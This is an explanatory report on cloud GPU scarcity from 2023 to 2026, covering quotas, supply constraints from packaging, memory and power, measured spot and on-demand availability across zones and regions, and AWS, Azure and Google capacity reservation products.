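Capacity limits an account when the account wants more machines than are free in the places it can use, and its remaining quota and budget would each cover more than are free. Established customers with large GPU quotas are the most likely to meet these conditions, and many did during the shortage that began in 2023. Even an account with a quota of one GPU can meet them if its zone has none free.

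The claim is false for trial accounts and most new accounts, which have no GPU quota. It is also misleading for customers whose provider refuses to raise their quota because of a shortage. More hardware might eventually help them, but the quota blocks their requests. Customers with a capacity reservation are a separate case because the provider has already set machines aside for them.

### What a nonbinding quota still does

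A quota with a shadow price of zero can bind later, when more machines become available. Suppose the owner of the 768-vCPU account halves its quota to 384 vCPUs, enough for two large machines, on a day when only one is free. The change has no effect that day. If ten machines become free overnight and a program keeps requesting more, the account stops at two machines instead of four. If the owner had instead doubled the quota, thinking it made no difference, the account would have reached eight.

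The quota also has this effect in regions the owner never checks. A customer that can't fill its quota in Ohio may have the same quota in a region with spare machines, where a faulty script or a provisioning agent could use all of it. AWS can also raise quotas automatically as an account's usage grows, so an owner who counts on a quota as a fixed cap may find that it has risen.

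## The GPU shortage from 2023 to 2026

GPUs became scarce in the cloud in 2023. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had set off a rush to train and run AI models, and factories could not make enough GPUs. The shortage eased for some customers in 2024 and then returned. By 2025 the main cause was a lack of finished data centres and electricity at the largest providers. In 2026 memory chips ran short, and ordinary servers also became harder to get.

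### What "shortage" can mean

Suppose a provider orders 10,000 GPUs for a region and the factory delivers 8,000. The provider has space and electricity for 6,000, and it has promised 5,700 of those to customers with long contracts, which leaves 300 for everyone else.

People could call any of these gaps a GPU shortage. The factory has not made 2,000 of the GPUs, and another 2,000 sit in storage because the provider has no powered place to run them. The 5,700 under contract are working or ready to work, but a customer without a contract can't use them.

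More supply at one stage doesn't necessarily mean more at the next. If a provider lacks the electricity to run the GPUs it already has, another 1,000 from the factory would go into storage. Electricity for another 1,000 would bring more GPUs into service, but customers without a contract would get none of them if the provider had already sold them all. Those customers see the same insufficient-capacity error whatever the cause.

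### Packaging and memory in 2023

A data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's H100 consists of a large processor with stacks of memory beside it. These stacks, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), are made of ordinary memory chips layered so that data can move in and out much faster. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's processors, mounts the processor and the HBM on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. A shortage of either HBM or packaging capacity can therefore limit GPU production even when there are plenty of processors.

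In July 2023, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that the company could make enough processors but that packaging capacity was very tight. In September its chairman, Mark Liu, said TSMC could meet about 80 per cent of customers' packaging needs and expected the shortage to last about a year and a half. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was also short. SK Hynix, the leading supplier, announced in October that it had already sold all the HBM it would make in 2024.

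The shortage soon affected cloud providers. In its July 2023 annual report, Microsoft added GPUs to the list of supplies its data centres depend on, alongside land and energy. The same month, AWS launched the p5.48xlarge at $98.32 an hour, or $12.29 for each of its eight H100s. Smaller cloud companies specialising in GPUs charged less but often wanted long commitments.

### Who got relief in 2024

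TSMC roughly doubled its packaging output in 2024, and the wait for H100s shrank. In February 2024, UBS analysts estimated that the wait had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months.

Rental prices fell further than shorter waits alone would suggest. Eugene Cheah, who runs an AI company, wrote in October 2024 that H100s had once rented for about $8 an hour and that several sellers now offered them for around $2. He attributed part of the fall to companies that had reserved GPUs for long periods, found they didn't need them all and resold the time. Until then, these GPUs had been unavailable on the open market only because they were reserved.

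The relief mainly helped customers who could use H100s from a small provider or a reseller. Customers who wanted Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, still had to wait. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, warned in November 2024 that demand would exceed supply for several quarters. Customers of the largest clouds did not necessarily benefit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the BG2 podcast in December 2024 that Microsoft was limited by electricity, not chip supply.

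On-demand prices at the big providers were slow to reflect changes in supply. AWS kept its H100 price until June 2025, then cut it by 44 per cent, to about $6.88 per GPU-hour. AWS doesn't raise this price when a zone fills up, so the cut doesn't show that H100s had become easy to get there. Spot prices and prices at smaller providers are a better guide to availability because they respond more quickly to supply and demand.

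### Space and power in 2025

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July 2025 that power was the company's biggest constraint, ahead of chips. In September, Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, called power "now the scarce resource" in remarks published by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kurian had a reason to stress the point because he was promoting the energy efficiency of Google's own AI chips, but Google's competitors described the same problem.

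Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors on the company's earnings call of 29 October 2025 that Microsoft had not really been short of GPUs or CPUs in the past few years. "We were short the space or the power," she said. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's 2023 annual report, which listed GPUs among the supplies that could run short. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the family that includes the H100, in 2024, about twice as many as any other American company. A customer that large may well run out of buildings first, while smaller buyers are still waiting for chips.

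Data centres take much longer to add than servers. Jassy later explained that Amazon has to invest in a data centre about two years before it can install servers, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026). It can order the servers a few months ahead. A provider that underestimates demand can therefore correct its chip order within the year, if manufacturers have chips to sell, but correcting its building plans takes longer.

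Some GPUs ended up in storage. Nadella told the BG2 podcast around the start of November 2025 that Microsoft could have chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and said this was its problem at the time. He said the company lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling ready for equipment. He did not say how many GPUs were affected.

The reverse also happened, with buildings that had no electricity. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two new data centres in Santa Clara, California, might stand empty for years because the local utility could not yet supply them with power. Their owners, Digital Realty and Stack Infrastructure, had planned for about 48 megawatts each. Reports like this are evidence of a shortage of places to install GPUs rather than of idle GPUs, since an empty building doesn't contain any.

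Demand kept growing while the providers added capacity. According to CIO Dive, Hood said Microsoft's revenue "could be higher" without the shortage, but she could not say exactly how much. She expected the shortage to last at least until the end of Microsoft's financial year in June 2026, and said she had thought the company would catch up sooner. Fortune (2025) reported that Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, told staff in November 2025 that the company had to double its capacity for serving AI products every six months and reach "the next 1000x in four to five years". Doubling every six months multiplies capacity by 256 after four years and by 1,024 after five. Vahdat's target was for the work Google's systems can do, which better chips and software also increase, so Google does not need a thousand times as many GPUs to reach it.

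### Memory again in 2026

The memory shortage of 2026 was broader than the one in 2023 because HBM competes with ordinary memory for factory capacity. Micron, one of the three large memory makers, has estimated that HBM3E, a recent version of HBM, takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary server memory. The 141 GB of HBM3E in an Nvidia H200 therefore takes about as much capacity as 420 GB of ordinary server memory, enough to fill a sizeable server.

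Memory makers shifted more of their production to HBM, and ordinary memory became scarce and expensive. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. Later that month it told investors that it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand from several key customers.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, discussed why 2026 was the year of the supply crunch, with memory and power as the constraints, in *The history and future of AI at Google, with Sundar Pichai*, an April 2026 episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint. PPC Land reports that he regards the number of silicon wafers entering chip factories as the more fundamental constraint, because money can't raise it quickly. He considered power and building permits easier to solve, though he complained that permits are slow even in states that welcome construction, such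 as Texas and Nevada.

Memory also made the hardware more expensive. Amazon's capital spending was $128 billion in 2025, and it planned to spend $200 billion in 2026. In July 2026 it raised that plan to $220 billion, and Jassy gave the cost of memory chips as the main reason, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). Most of the extra $20 billion pays for more expensive parts rather than more machines, so the increase overstates how much capacity Amazon is adding.

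Space and power remained scarce. Microsoft (2026) reported in July that it had added a gigawatt of capacity in the past quarter and expected to roughly double its total in two years. It had also nearly halved the time between a GPU's arrival at its largest regions and its first use, which reduces the number of GPUs waiting to be switched on. But *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that some outside suppliers were still late in the quarter that ended in September.

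### Sold out through 2027

On 30 July 2026 Jassy told investors that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet Amazon's demand that year. He expected the same in 2027 and called the demand already in place for 2028 "striking", according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026).

In October, on a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Jassy said AWS's capacity was sold out for 2026 and "largely sold out" for 2027, with "a good chunk" of 2028 gone too. The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* (2026) gives the full quotation, in which he says AWS has largely sold "all the big chunks" but always leaves "a certain amount" for on-demand use, including its ordinary rental service, EC2, and Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Headlines nonetheless reported his remarks as AWS running out of capacity.

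A customer who wants thousands of GPUs for 2027 may therefore be unable to get them from AWS, even while another customer can start a single machine on demand. Jassy did not disclose how much capacity AWS keeps back or how much of it consists of GPUs. He was also talking about AWS's capacity in general, which includes Amazon's own AI chip, Trainium, for which OpenAI and Anthropic have made multi-year commitments measured in gigawatts.

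Jassy had a reason to emphasise demand, since investors were worried about Amazon's spending. In the same interview, he argued that the company "could invest a lot more" (Reuters, *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says*, 2026). Amazon's accounts partly support him, showing contracts for about $496 billion of future business at the end of June, mostly for AWS. However, as EconoTimes pointed out, these figures don't show how much capacity customers will use each year, so nobody outside Amazon can use them to check whether 2027 is nearly full.

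Microsoft also reported in July that demand exceeded capacity, though it did not describe any future year as sold out. Hood called the imbalance "relatively extreme" and cited rising spot-market prices as further evidence. The shortage had continued past the end of June 2026, the deadline she had given the previous October. AWS had already raised the price of Capacity Blocks, which reserve GPUs for a set period, by about 15 per cent in January.

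Google was also short of capacity. Pichai said in an interview published on 20 October 2026 that a new customer looking for capacity in 2027 would find it "incredibly difficult" to secure, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He said the 2026 supply resulted from decisions he made in 2024. Google had leased short-term capacity from others to help some of its customers.

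Cloud customers also compete with the providers' own projects. Google allocates computing capacity to Google DeepMind, its AI research division, before planning for its other businesses. Pichai acknowledged that this reduces the company's cloud revenue in the short term. Microsoft supplies chips to Copilot, its AI assistant, before it serves Azure customers, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hood told investors in 2025 that Microsoft had to divide new capacity among Azure, its own applications, research and the replacement of old servers. A provider can therefore install many GPUs without adding any for customers to rent.

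Long contracts keep capacity out of that pool for years. Jassy told investors that customers usually commit to AI capacity for at least five years, so most of the capacity AWS has sold for 2027 will still be unavailable to other customers in 2028.

New construction may not end the shortage soon. AWS plans to have twice as much power at the end of 2027 as it had in 2025. Its sales grew by 39 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate they would nearly double in two years. Azure's sales grew by 48 per cent, and at that rate they would more than double. Sales are only a rough measure of computing, because prices change and newer chips do more work per watt. But if demand keeps growing at these rates, doubling the power would do little more than keep up with it, leaving much of the existing shortage in place.

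### Ordinary servers

AI agents have spread the shortage beyond GPUs. The language model behind an agent usually runs on GPUs or similar chips, but much of the agent's work, such as running programs, searching databases and opening websites, happens on ordinary processors, or CPUs. Training agents also uses CPUs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. If it makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 programming tasks at once, the developer needs 16,000 separate environments in which to run and test the code.

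All three large providers have described this effect. Jassy attributed some of the growth in AWS's ordinary cloud business to reinforcement learning and agents' use of tools. Nadella told investors in July 2026 that CPUs are "just as important as GPUs" for running agents. Kurian made a similar point about Google's customers, who buy computing, storage and databases for the agents they build (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). These statements establish that demand rose, though providers also like to tell investors that one product helps to sell another.

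Intel, a leading maker of server CPUs, also reported that a lack of packaging, memory and other components was limiting its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026), so CPUs and GPUs were short of some of the same inputs. Ordinary servers also need the memory that HBM production displaces, and Jassy has described having to choose between memory for AI chips and memory for the rest of the cloud. He promised not to take capacity from existing AWS customers to serve AI buyers, but that promise doesn't guarantee machines for new customers.

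InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that engineers discussing Jassy's October remarks described trouble getting ordinary EC2 machines on demand, and similar limits at other providers. Their accounts fit those of the two Azure customers, James and Kamran, who could not start ordinary machines in Britain and the eastern United States in 2026. But people who got their machines without trouble have little reason to post about it, so we can't tell from these reports how often ordinary requests fail. The evidence for a CPU shortage is also more recent and more limited than the evidence for a GPU shortage.

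### Idle GPUs

Many companies leave GPUs idle while others can't get any. ClearML, which sells software for sharing GPUs, surveyed companies in 2024 with the AI Infrastructure Alliance, an industry group. Only 7 per cent of respondents said they used more than 85 per cent of their GPUs at peak times, and 15 per cent said they used less than half. These were the companies' own estimates, and ClearML benefits if managers worry about waste.

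GPUs assigned to a job can also sit idle much of the time. *An Empirical Study on Low GPU Utilization of Deep Learning Jobs* (Gao et al., 2024) examined 400 jobs at Microsoft that kept their GPUs working half the time or less. Common causes included slow data handling, which left the GPUs waiting for data. Small changes to the code could have fixed about 85 per cent of the problems. The researchers chose these jobs because they were inefficient, so the results explain how the waste arises but not how common it is.

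*MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that developers in China had built hundreds of AI data centres during a rush of investment and that, by some local estimates, up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was idle. Many of the centres were in remote places with cheap electricity, too far from users for services that need fast responses, or had hardware that didn't suit customers. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

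All this is good evidence that the shortage was not simply a matter of too few GPUs, all in full use. But the idle GPUs were not necessarily available to cloud customers. A company that has paid for 100 GPUs and uses 60 can run more of its own work, but the other 40 don't appear in AWS's stock. Other customers can use them only if the company gives them up or resells the time, as some H100 holders did in 2024. Scarcity discourages companies from doing so because they may not be able to get the GPUs back when they need them, so the shortage can add to the number of idle GPUs.

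Better use of existing hardware does help when the provider makes the improvement. In the quarter that ended in June 2026, Microsoft got more capacity out of the CPUs and GPUs it already had and sold it almost at once, so Azure grew faster than Microsoft had expected. Some of Microsoft's capacity had been going to waste during the shortage while customers waited for it.

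## How often GPUs can be obtained

Kim and colleagues point out that cloud providers don't publish how often customers can get spot machines. The best figures come from researchers who repeatedly requested machines and recorded what they got. Their results vary widely. A customer who wants one GPU in any of several regions can nearly always find one, while a customer who wants eight in a particular zone may wait all day.

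### Eight A100s on demand

In April 2024, Strati, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly requested eight on-demand A100 GPUs in each of two Google Cloud zones (*Sailor*, 2025). One zone took seven hours to supply all eight, and the other had not done so when the test ended after eight hours.

In *ML Training with Cloud GPU Shortages*, Strati, Elvinger and colleagues (2024) had already run a similar test in three regions. Every two hours for a day, they requested eight machines with one A100 each, and they released any they got before the next attempt. Google granted only a small fraction of the requests. Each machine needed only one free GPU, so the failures weren't caused by free GPUs being spread across different servers.

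Releasing the GPUs probably made the results worse, because a customer who keeps each GPU as it arrives can accumulate eight as other customers release theirs.

These tests are short and cover one GPU model at one provider, so they can't give a general failure rate. They do show that an on-demand customer could be unable to get a modest number of GPUs for hours, at a time when the wait to buy H100s was already shrinking.

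### Spot GPUs in one region

Researchers have much longer records for spot machines, which are cheaper to test. In *Can't Be Late*, Wu, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tried to start spot machines on AWS every ten minutes and immediately shut down any that started. In a two-week trace that began on 26 October 2022, a machine with one Nvidia V100, an older GPU, was available 68 per cent of the time in one zone of the Oregon region and 60 per cent in another. Spot GPUs were therefore already unreliable before the shortage that began in 2023. On-demand customers may still have been getting machines, since spot capacity can run out first.

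*SkyServe* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used traces from the same project to study whole regions. In a three-week trace of 16 machines with one V100 each, spot GPUs were unavailable in all zones of one AWS region at once 33.1 per cent of the time. The trace probably dates from late summer 2023, because SkyPilot's *Spot Traces* lists a 16-machine V100 trace that began on 27 August that year, although it gives the length as about two weeks.

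Mao and colleagues attribute such gaps to the region running out of capacity or to "quota issues", without separating the two, so the region may have been out of GPUs for less than 33.1 per cent of the time. In their own experiments, which ran for about 22 hours in total, AWS's Oregon region had no spot GPUs 21 per cent of the time.

GPUs were much harder to get than ordinary servers. Mao and colleagues found spot GPUs available between 16.7 and 90.4 per cent of the time, compared with 95.6 to 99.9 per cent for spot CPUs. The GPU figures are for V100 machines on AWS and the CPU figures are for machines on Google Cloud, so differences between the providers may account for part of the gap. But AWS's own figures also show a gap, with a typical chance of interruption above 20 per cent for spot GPUs and below 5 per cent for spot CPUs.

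More recent traces cover newer GPUs. For *SkyNomad*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) requested 16 spot machines with one H100 each in 13 Google Cloud zones, every ten minutes for 14 days, at a cost of about $9,000. The zone asia-south2-b in India had capacity about 95 per cent of the time, while us-west1-b in Oregon was largely unavailable. In Virginia, us-east4-b tended to have machines at night and none during the day. In Singapore, asia-southeast1-c was highly available in the first half of the trace and completely unavailable in the second.

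*ShuntServe* (Jeong, Song and colleagues, 2026) checked the availability of spot GPUs in AWS's Oregon region every hour from 13 to 18 March 2026. H100s were available 28.64 per cent of the time, and the newer B200s were never available. The supply of cheaper GPUs such as the L4, A10G and L40S was often steadier, and they were available at times when the most powerful ones were not. Six days of data from one region are weak evidence about B200s elsewhere, but they show that the shortage depended heavily on the model of GPU.

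### Why failures come together

Cloud providers tend to reclaim spot machines of the same type in the same zone at about the same time. Kim and colleagues recorded 2,635 interruptions on AWS and Azure. When a provider reclaimed several machines of one type in one zone, an interruption came less than three minutes before or after another in 92.9 per cent of cases. They explain that these machines draw on a common pool, and the provider reclaims machines from across the pool when it runs low.

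New requests follow the same pattern. Wu and colleagues tracked groups of 4 and 16 V100 machines and found that, more than 94 per cent of the time, either the whole group was available or none of it was. Failing to get one machine therefore suggests that the rest of the group is unavailable too.

Mao and colleagues compared eight AWS zones in three regions over two months. They found that interruptions were also correlated between zones in the same region, but there was little or no correlation between regions. Li and colleagues likewise found that H100 interruptions rarely occurred in several regions at once.

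The way customers respond to shortages probably explains why regions behave so differently from zones, though the traces don't establish this. Customers whose zone is full often try another zone in the same region, which spreads the shortage. Fewer try another region, where they need separate quota and may have to move their data. Regions in different time zones also have their busiest hours at different times.

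### Searching several regions

Suppose a customer can use any of *n* regions, and region *i* has no suitable machine a fraction *p*ᵢ of the time. If the regions run out independently, the chance that they are all out at once is the product of these fractions. The chance of finding a machine somewhere is therefore:

chance of success = 1 − (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)

At the 33.1 per cent failure rate from the V100 trace, two regions would both be out of GPUs 11 per cent of the time, and three would all be out 3.6 per cent of the time. Four would all be out about 1.2 per cent of the time (0.331⁴), so the chance of finding a machine in one of them would be about 98.8 per cent.

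In the traces, GPUs were available more often when the search covered more zones and regions. When Mao and colleagues widened the search from one zone to nine zones in three AWS regions, the availability of V100s rose from 68.2 to 99.2 per cent. For machines with four A100s on Google Cloud, it rose from 29.9 per cent in one zone to 95.8 per cent across six zones in five regions. Li and colleagues say that availability in the earlier V100 and A100 work approaches 99 per cent with more than four regions, which slightly overstates the A100 result. They report similar behaviour for H100s with six regions.

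The close match between 98.8 and 99.2 per cent is partly luck, because the two figures come from different traces and different numbers of regions. The 99.2 per cent trace alone provides a better test of independence. If its nine zones had failed independently at the single-zone rate of 31.8 per cent, all nine would have been unavailable at once 0.003 per cent of the time. They were all unavailable 0.8 per cent of the time, roughly 240 times as often. The nine zones therefore gave about the same availability as four independent zones with that failure rate. This fits the finding that zones in one region tend to run out together.

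The A100 figure, by contrast, is lower than the formula predicts. Six independent zones that each failed 70.1 per cent of the time would all be out about 12 per cent of the time, but the observed figure was 4.2 per cent. The most likely reason is that some of the other zones were better supplied than the one Mao and colleagues started with. One well-supplied region can reduce the chance of failure more than several poor ones. Adding a region that is out 5 per cent of the time cuts that chance to 5 per cent, whereas three regions that are each out half the time cut it only to 12.5 per cent. A region that never has the GPU does not reduce it at all, so searching more regions would not help if they were all like Oregon in the B200 trace.

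The formula also fails if something causes a shortage everywhere at once, such as the release of a popular AI model. If this happens 2 per cent of the time, but the regions are otherwise independent and each is still out of GPUs 33.1 per cent of the time overall, the chance that all four are out rises from 1.2 to about 3 per cent. If the four regions always ran out together, searching all of them would be no better than searching one.

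A customer can use only the regions where it has quota. Li and colleagues' quota gave them access to only two European regions. The best-supplied region may also be expensive. In the Indian zone with 95 per cent availability, the spot price was about four times the cheapest spot price and close to the on-demand price.

### Trying again in the same zone

The same formula does not apply to repeated attempts made a few minutes apart, because a shortage that causes the first refusal is usually still there for the second. If a zone refuses 33.1 per cent of requests, the chance that four such attempts all fail is therefore higher than the 1.2 per cent calculated for four regions. Wu and colleagues saw V100s stay unavailable for hours or even days. Li and colleagues cite a worst case in which a region had no spot GPUs for 72 hours, during which a program that retried every ten minutes would fail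 432 times in a row.

A simple model gives an idea of the difference. Suppose a zone is out of GPUs 33.1 per cent of the time, in outages that last 12 hours on average, and that an outage is equally likely to end in any ten-minute interval. The chance that it ends in a given interval is 1 in 72. A customer who tries every ten minutes then has this chance of failing four times in a row:

0.331 × (71/72)³ ≈ 0.32

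The three extra attempts reduced the chance of failure only from 33 to 32 per cent. One attempt in each of four independent regions would have reduced it to 1.2 per cent in the same half-hour.

Retrying works if the customer can wait longer than the outage. In this model, a customer who keeps trying for a day has about a 4 per cent chance of still being without a machine. Real outages are less regular than the model's. A customer in Virginia whose request failed in the afternoon could have tried again that night, while one in Singapore might have waited a week. Sending requests every minute rather than every ten would find a free machine slightly sooner, but wouldn't end the shortage.

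### On-demand machines as a fallback

Most of these traces concern spot machines, and a customer who can't get one can pay more for an on-demand machine. Li and colleagues assume in their model that an on-demand launch always succeeds. Wu and colleagues make the same assumption but acknowledge in a footnote that some on-demand types can run out. In the *Sailor* test, one of the two zones failed to supply eight A100s in eight hours, which contradicts the assumption for A100s in a single zone.

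The assumption is more accurate for customers who need one machine and can look in several places. Mao and colleagues ran AI models on AWS with spot machines in three regions and started on-demand machines whenever they lost a spot machine. They found on-demand machines "typically obtainable across regions and clouds". Their machines had eight A10Gs or four T4s, which are less powerful GPUs than the A100, so this result doesn't conflict with *Sailor*'s.

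Li and colleagues provide more recent but indirect evidence from experiments on AWS. They trained AI models with several scheduling methods, on single machines with four L4s, four A10Gs or eight A100s. Each job needed about 30 hours of computing and had 45 hours to finish. In the Tokyo region, spot L4 machines were unavailable more than 70 per cent of the time, and when a method was restricted to that region, most of its spending had to go to on-demand machines. Every job still met its deadline, so on-demand machines were available in time when the jobs needed them, at least in the regions and weeks the researchers tested.

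Li and colleagues' own method, which could move the job between regions, finished the L4 job on spot machines alone. It lost several machines and once waited nearly four hours because the cheap regions had none available and the others weren't worth their price. The job survived these interruptions because it regularly saved its progress and could resume in another region. Jobs like this can continue through a shortage if the customer accepts some delay and pays to move the saved data.

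### One GPU or many linked ones

Large requests are harder to fill for reasons that the multi-region formula leaves out. Wu and colleagues tested machines with one GPU and machines with eight in the same two Oregon zones during the two weeks in 2022. The table gives the share of time each machine was available. The K80 was already an old GPU then.

| Machine | Better-supplied zone | Worse-supplied zone |
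|---|---|---|
| One V100 | 68% | 60% |
| Eight V100s | 34% | 33% |
| One K80 | 95% | 25% |
| Eight K80s | 59% | 55% |

The machine with eight V100s was available about half as often as the machine with one. With K80s, however, the single-GPU machine in one zone was available only 25 per cent of the time, less than half as often as the eight-GPU machine in either zone. A smaller machine is usually easier to get, but not always, because each machine type has its own supply and demand.

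The number of machines requested also affects availability. In a 24-hour test in four AWS regions, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KubePACS*, requested 50 spot machines at a time, of various types. They got close to 50 when the type had AWS's top availability score for a request of that size, but often fewer than 10 when it had the top score for one machine but not for 50. This test was not specific to GPUs, but Cheon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Node Spot Instances Availability Score Collection System*, found that the scores drop as the number of machines rises, most sharply for the category that includes GPU machines.

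GPUs can be hard to obtain even when there are enough in total. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) analyses records from an Alibaba system in which jobs requested only 43 per cent of the available GPU-hours. Matching jobs to suitable machines was still difficult because the machines differed in GPU model, number of GPUs and processor cores per GPU. This was one company's own system, not a public cloud region, but it shows why a region could refuse a large request even when more than half its GPUs are unused.

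A customer who needs many GPUs for one job can try to gather them from several zones or regions, but the job may then run slowly. Strati and colleagues measured data transfer speeds between single-A100 machines on Google Cloud in 2024. The speed was 1.45 gigabytes a second within a zone and 1.42 between zones in the same region. It fell to 0.63 between American regions and to 0.18 between the United States and Europe, about an eighth of the speed within a zone.

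How much training slows when it is spread across regions depends on how the customer divides the work. In data parallelism, every GPU (or group of GPUs) has a full copy of the model and trains it on different data, and the copies have to be synchronised after each step. Strati and colleagues found that spreading this training across regions slowed it severely. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU handles a few layers of the model and passes its results to the next. This requires less communication, and spreading it across regions caused only a modest slowdown. Machines built for the largest training jobs have much faster connections within a zone, so connection speed drops more when a job extends beyond it.

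Searching nearby zones can still help. In *Sailor*, Strati and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants 32 A100s but finds only 16 in one zone. Adding 16 more from a second zone in the same region made training 1.87 times as fast as with the first 16 alone, while adding 16 V100s from the original zone made it only 1.15 times as fast. The model had only 350 million parameters, so larger models may not gain as much.

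Customers can substitute other GPUs more easily when running a finished model than when training one. Jeong and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on a mixture of L4s, A10Gs and L40S GPUs, which are easier to get than H100s but much weaker. By the manufacturer's figures for raw arithmetic, matching one H100 takes about three L40S GPUs, eight L4s or fourteen A10Gs, and the slower links between them waste some of that power.

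In these results, scarcity means a delay for a patient customer who needs a single GPU or one small machine. A customer with quota in four or more reasonably well-supplied regions can expect to find a machine on the first search most of the time. A customer who insists on one zone may have to wait hours or occasionally days, but a simple script or a provisioning agent can easily do the waiting.

A customer who needs many linked GPUs of one recent type has far fewer options, because it can't combine single GPUs from several regions and each region is less likely to have the whole set than to have one machine. Even eight A100s, a small order for AI training, took seven hours to obtain in one zone and weren't obtained in the other before the test ended. None of these traces includes a request for hundreds of linked GPUs. The largest GPU requests were for 16 machines, so failure rates for big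 training jobs are probably higher than any figure here. A customer who relies on spot or on-demand machines for such a job may never get them all at once.

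## Reserved and scheduled GPU capacity

Customers who can't depend on finding available GPUs can pay a provider to hold some for them. An immediate reservation sets aside machines that are available now. Scheduled capacity covers fixed future dates or, in one Google product, gives the customer a place in a queue. The products differ most in whether the customer can cancel and whether the reserved GPUs count against the ordinary quota.

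| Product | Is the hardware assured? | When payment starts | Cancellation | Ordinary on-demand quota | Who in the account can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS immediate reservation | Yes, once active | At once | Any time | Uses it | Any matching launch, or only launches that name it |
| AWS future-dated reservation | Yes, once AWS accepts the request | On the start date | Possible, sometimes for a charge | Uses it from the day of the request | At first, only launches that name it |
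| AWS Capacity Block | Yes, once paid for | In full, on purchase | None | Doesn't use it | Only launches that name it |
| AWS SageMaker training plan | Yes, once paid for | In full, on purchase | None | Doesn't use it | SageMaker jobs and clusters that name it |
| Azure immediate reservation | Yes | At once | Any time | Uses it | Only machines that name its group |
| Google immediate reservation | Yes | At once | Any time, unless tied to a commitment | Uses it | Any matching launch, or only launches that name it |
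| Google calendar mode | Yes, once Google approves the request | On the start date | None after approval | Doesn't use it | Only launches that name it |
| Google flex-start | No, the request waits | When the machines start | Any time | Uses the preemptible quota instead | The machines in the request |

"Assured" means that the provider keeps the machines from other customers. A reserved server can still break down.

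### Discounts that hold no hardware

Some products with "reserved" in their name don't reserve capacity. According to AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations*, a regional Reserved Instance gives a discount for a one-year or three-year commitment, and a Savings Plan also gives a discount, but neither reserves capacity. A zonal Reserved Instance does. On Azure, a reserved instance can cut the price by up to about 70 per cent, according to rmmartins, but doesn't guarantee hardware.

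A company could therefore commit to three years of spending on GPU machines and still get an insufficient-capacity error on the first day. Customers can combine a capacity reservation, which holds the machines, with a discount plan, which lowers the bill.

### Immediate reservations

To reserve machines on AWS, a customer specifies the zone, instance type, operating system and quantity. If the zone has the machines, AWS sets them aside and starts charging the on-demand rate, whether or not the customer uses them. There is no minimum term. In June 2025, AWS set the rate for a p5.48xlarge, an H100 instance, at about $55 an hour, so four idle machines cost roughly $5,280 a day.

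An immediate reservation draws on the same stock as an ordinary launch, so it is little use to a customer who has already run into a shortage. On Azure, rmmartins writes, customers can't reserve sizes that are already out of stock. Reservations are more useful to customers who make them while machines are available and expect to need the machines when they are scarce. If on-demand machines followed the pattern that Li and colleagues found for spot H100s in Virginia, a customer could reserve them at night, when some are available, pay for the idle hours and use them in the morning.

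A customer can also build up a reservation gradually. AWS allows changes at any time, so a customer who needs eight machines could reserve the two that are free and add others as they become available. While waiting for the rest, the customer keeps the machines already reserved but has to pay for them.

Cancelling a reservation is easy but can be a mistake during a shortage. AWS warns that cancellation is immediate and irreversible. Machines already running in the reservation keep running at the ordinary rate, but the unused capacity returns to the shared pool, and a customer who requests it again an hour later gets no priority.

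Azure's version works similarly. Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservation* explains that each reservation covers one machine size in a region or zone, and that customers can create and delete reservations at any time. Creating a reservation requires quota, just as creating a machine does. Reservations aren't available for every GPU. Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China lists supported machines with V100, T4 and A10 GPUs but none with H100s.

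Google's immediate reservations also use standard quota. Since Google offers no standard quota for H200s and newer GPUs, customers have to get these GPUs through its scheduled products, as spot machines, or under a long commitment.

### Open and targeted reservations

A company that holds a reservation has to decide which launches may use it. AWS's *Concepts for Amazon EC2 Capacity Reservations* describes two settings. An open reservation, the default, can be used by any machine with the right instance type, operating system, zone and tenancy (whether the customer shares physical servers with others). For a targeted reservation, the launch request must also name the reservation.

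Suppose a company makes an open reservation for four p5.48xlarge machines in us-east-2a for Monday's training run. On Sunday night, an engineer starts one p5.48xlarge in the same zone for a test. The test machine takes one of the four reserved places, even though the engineer didn't specify the reservation and may not know it exists. On Monday, only three places are left for the training run. Its fourth machine has to come from unreserved capacity, and the launch fails if the zone is full. With a targeted reservation, the test would have needed unreserved capacity on Sunday.

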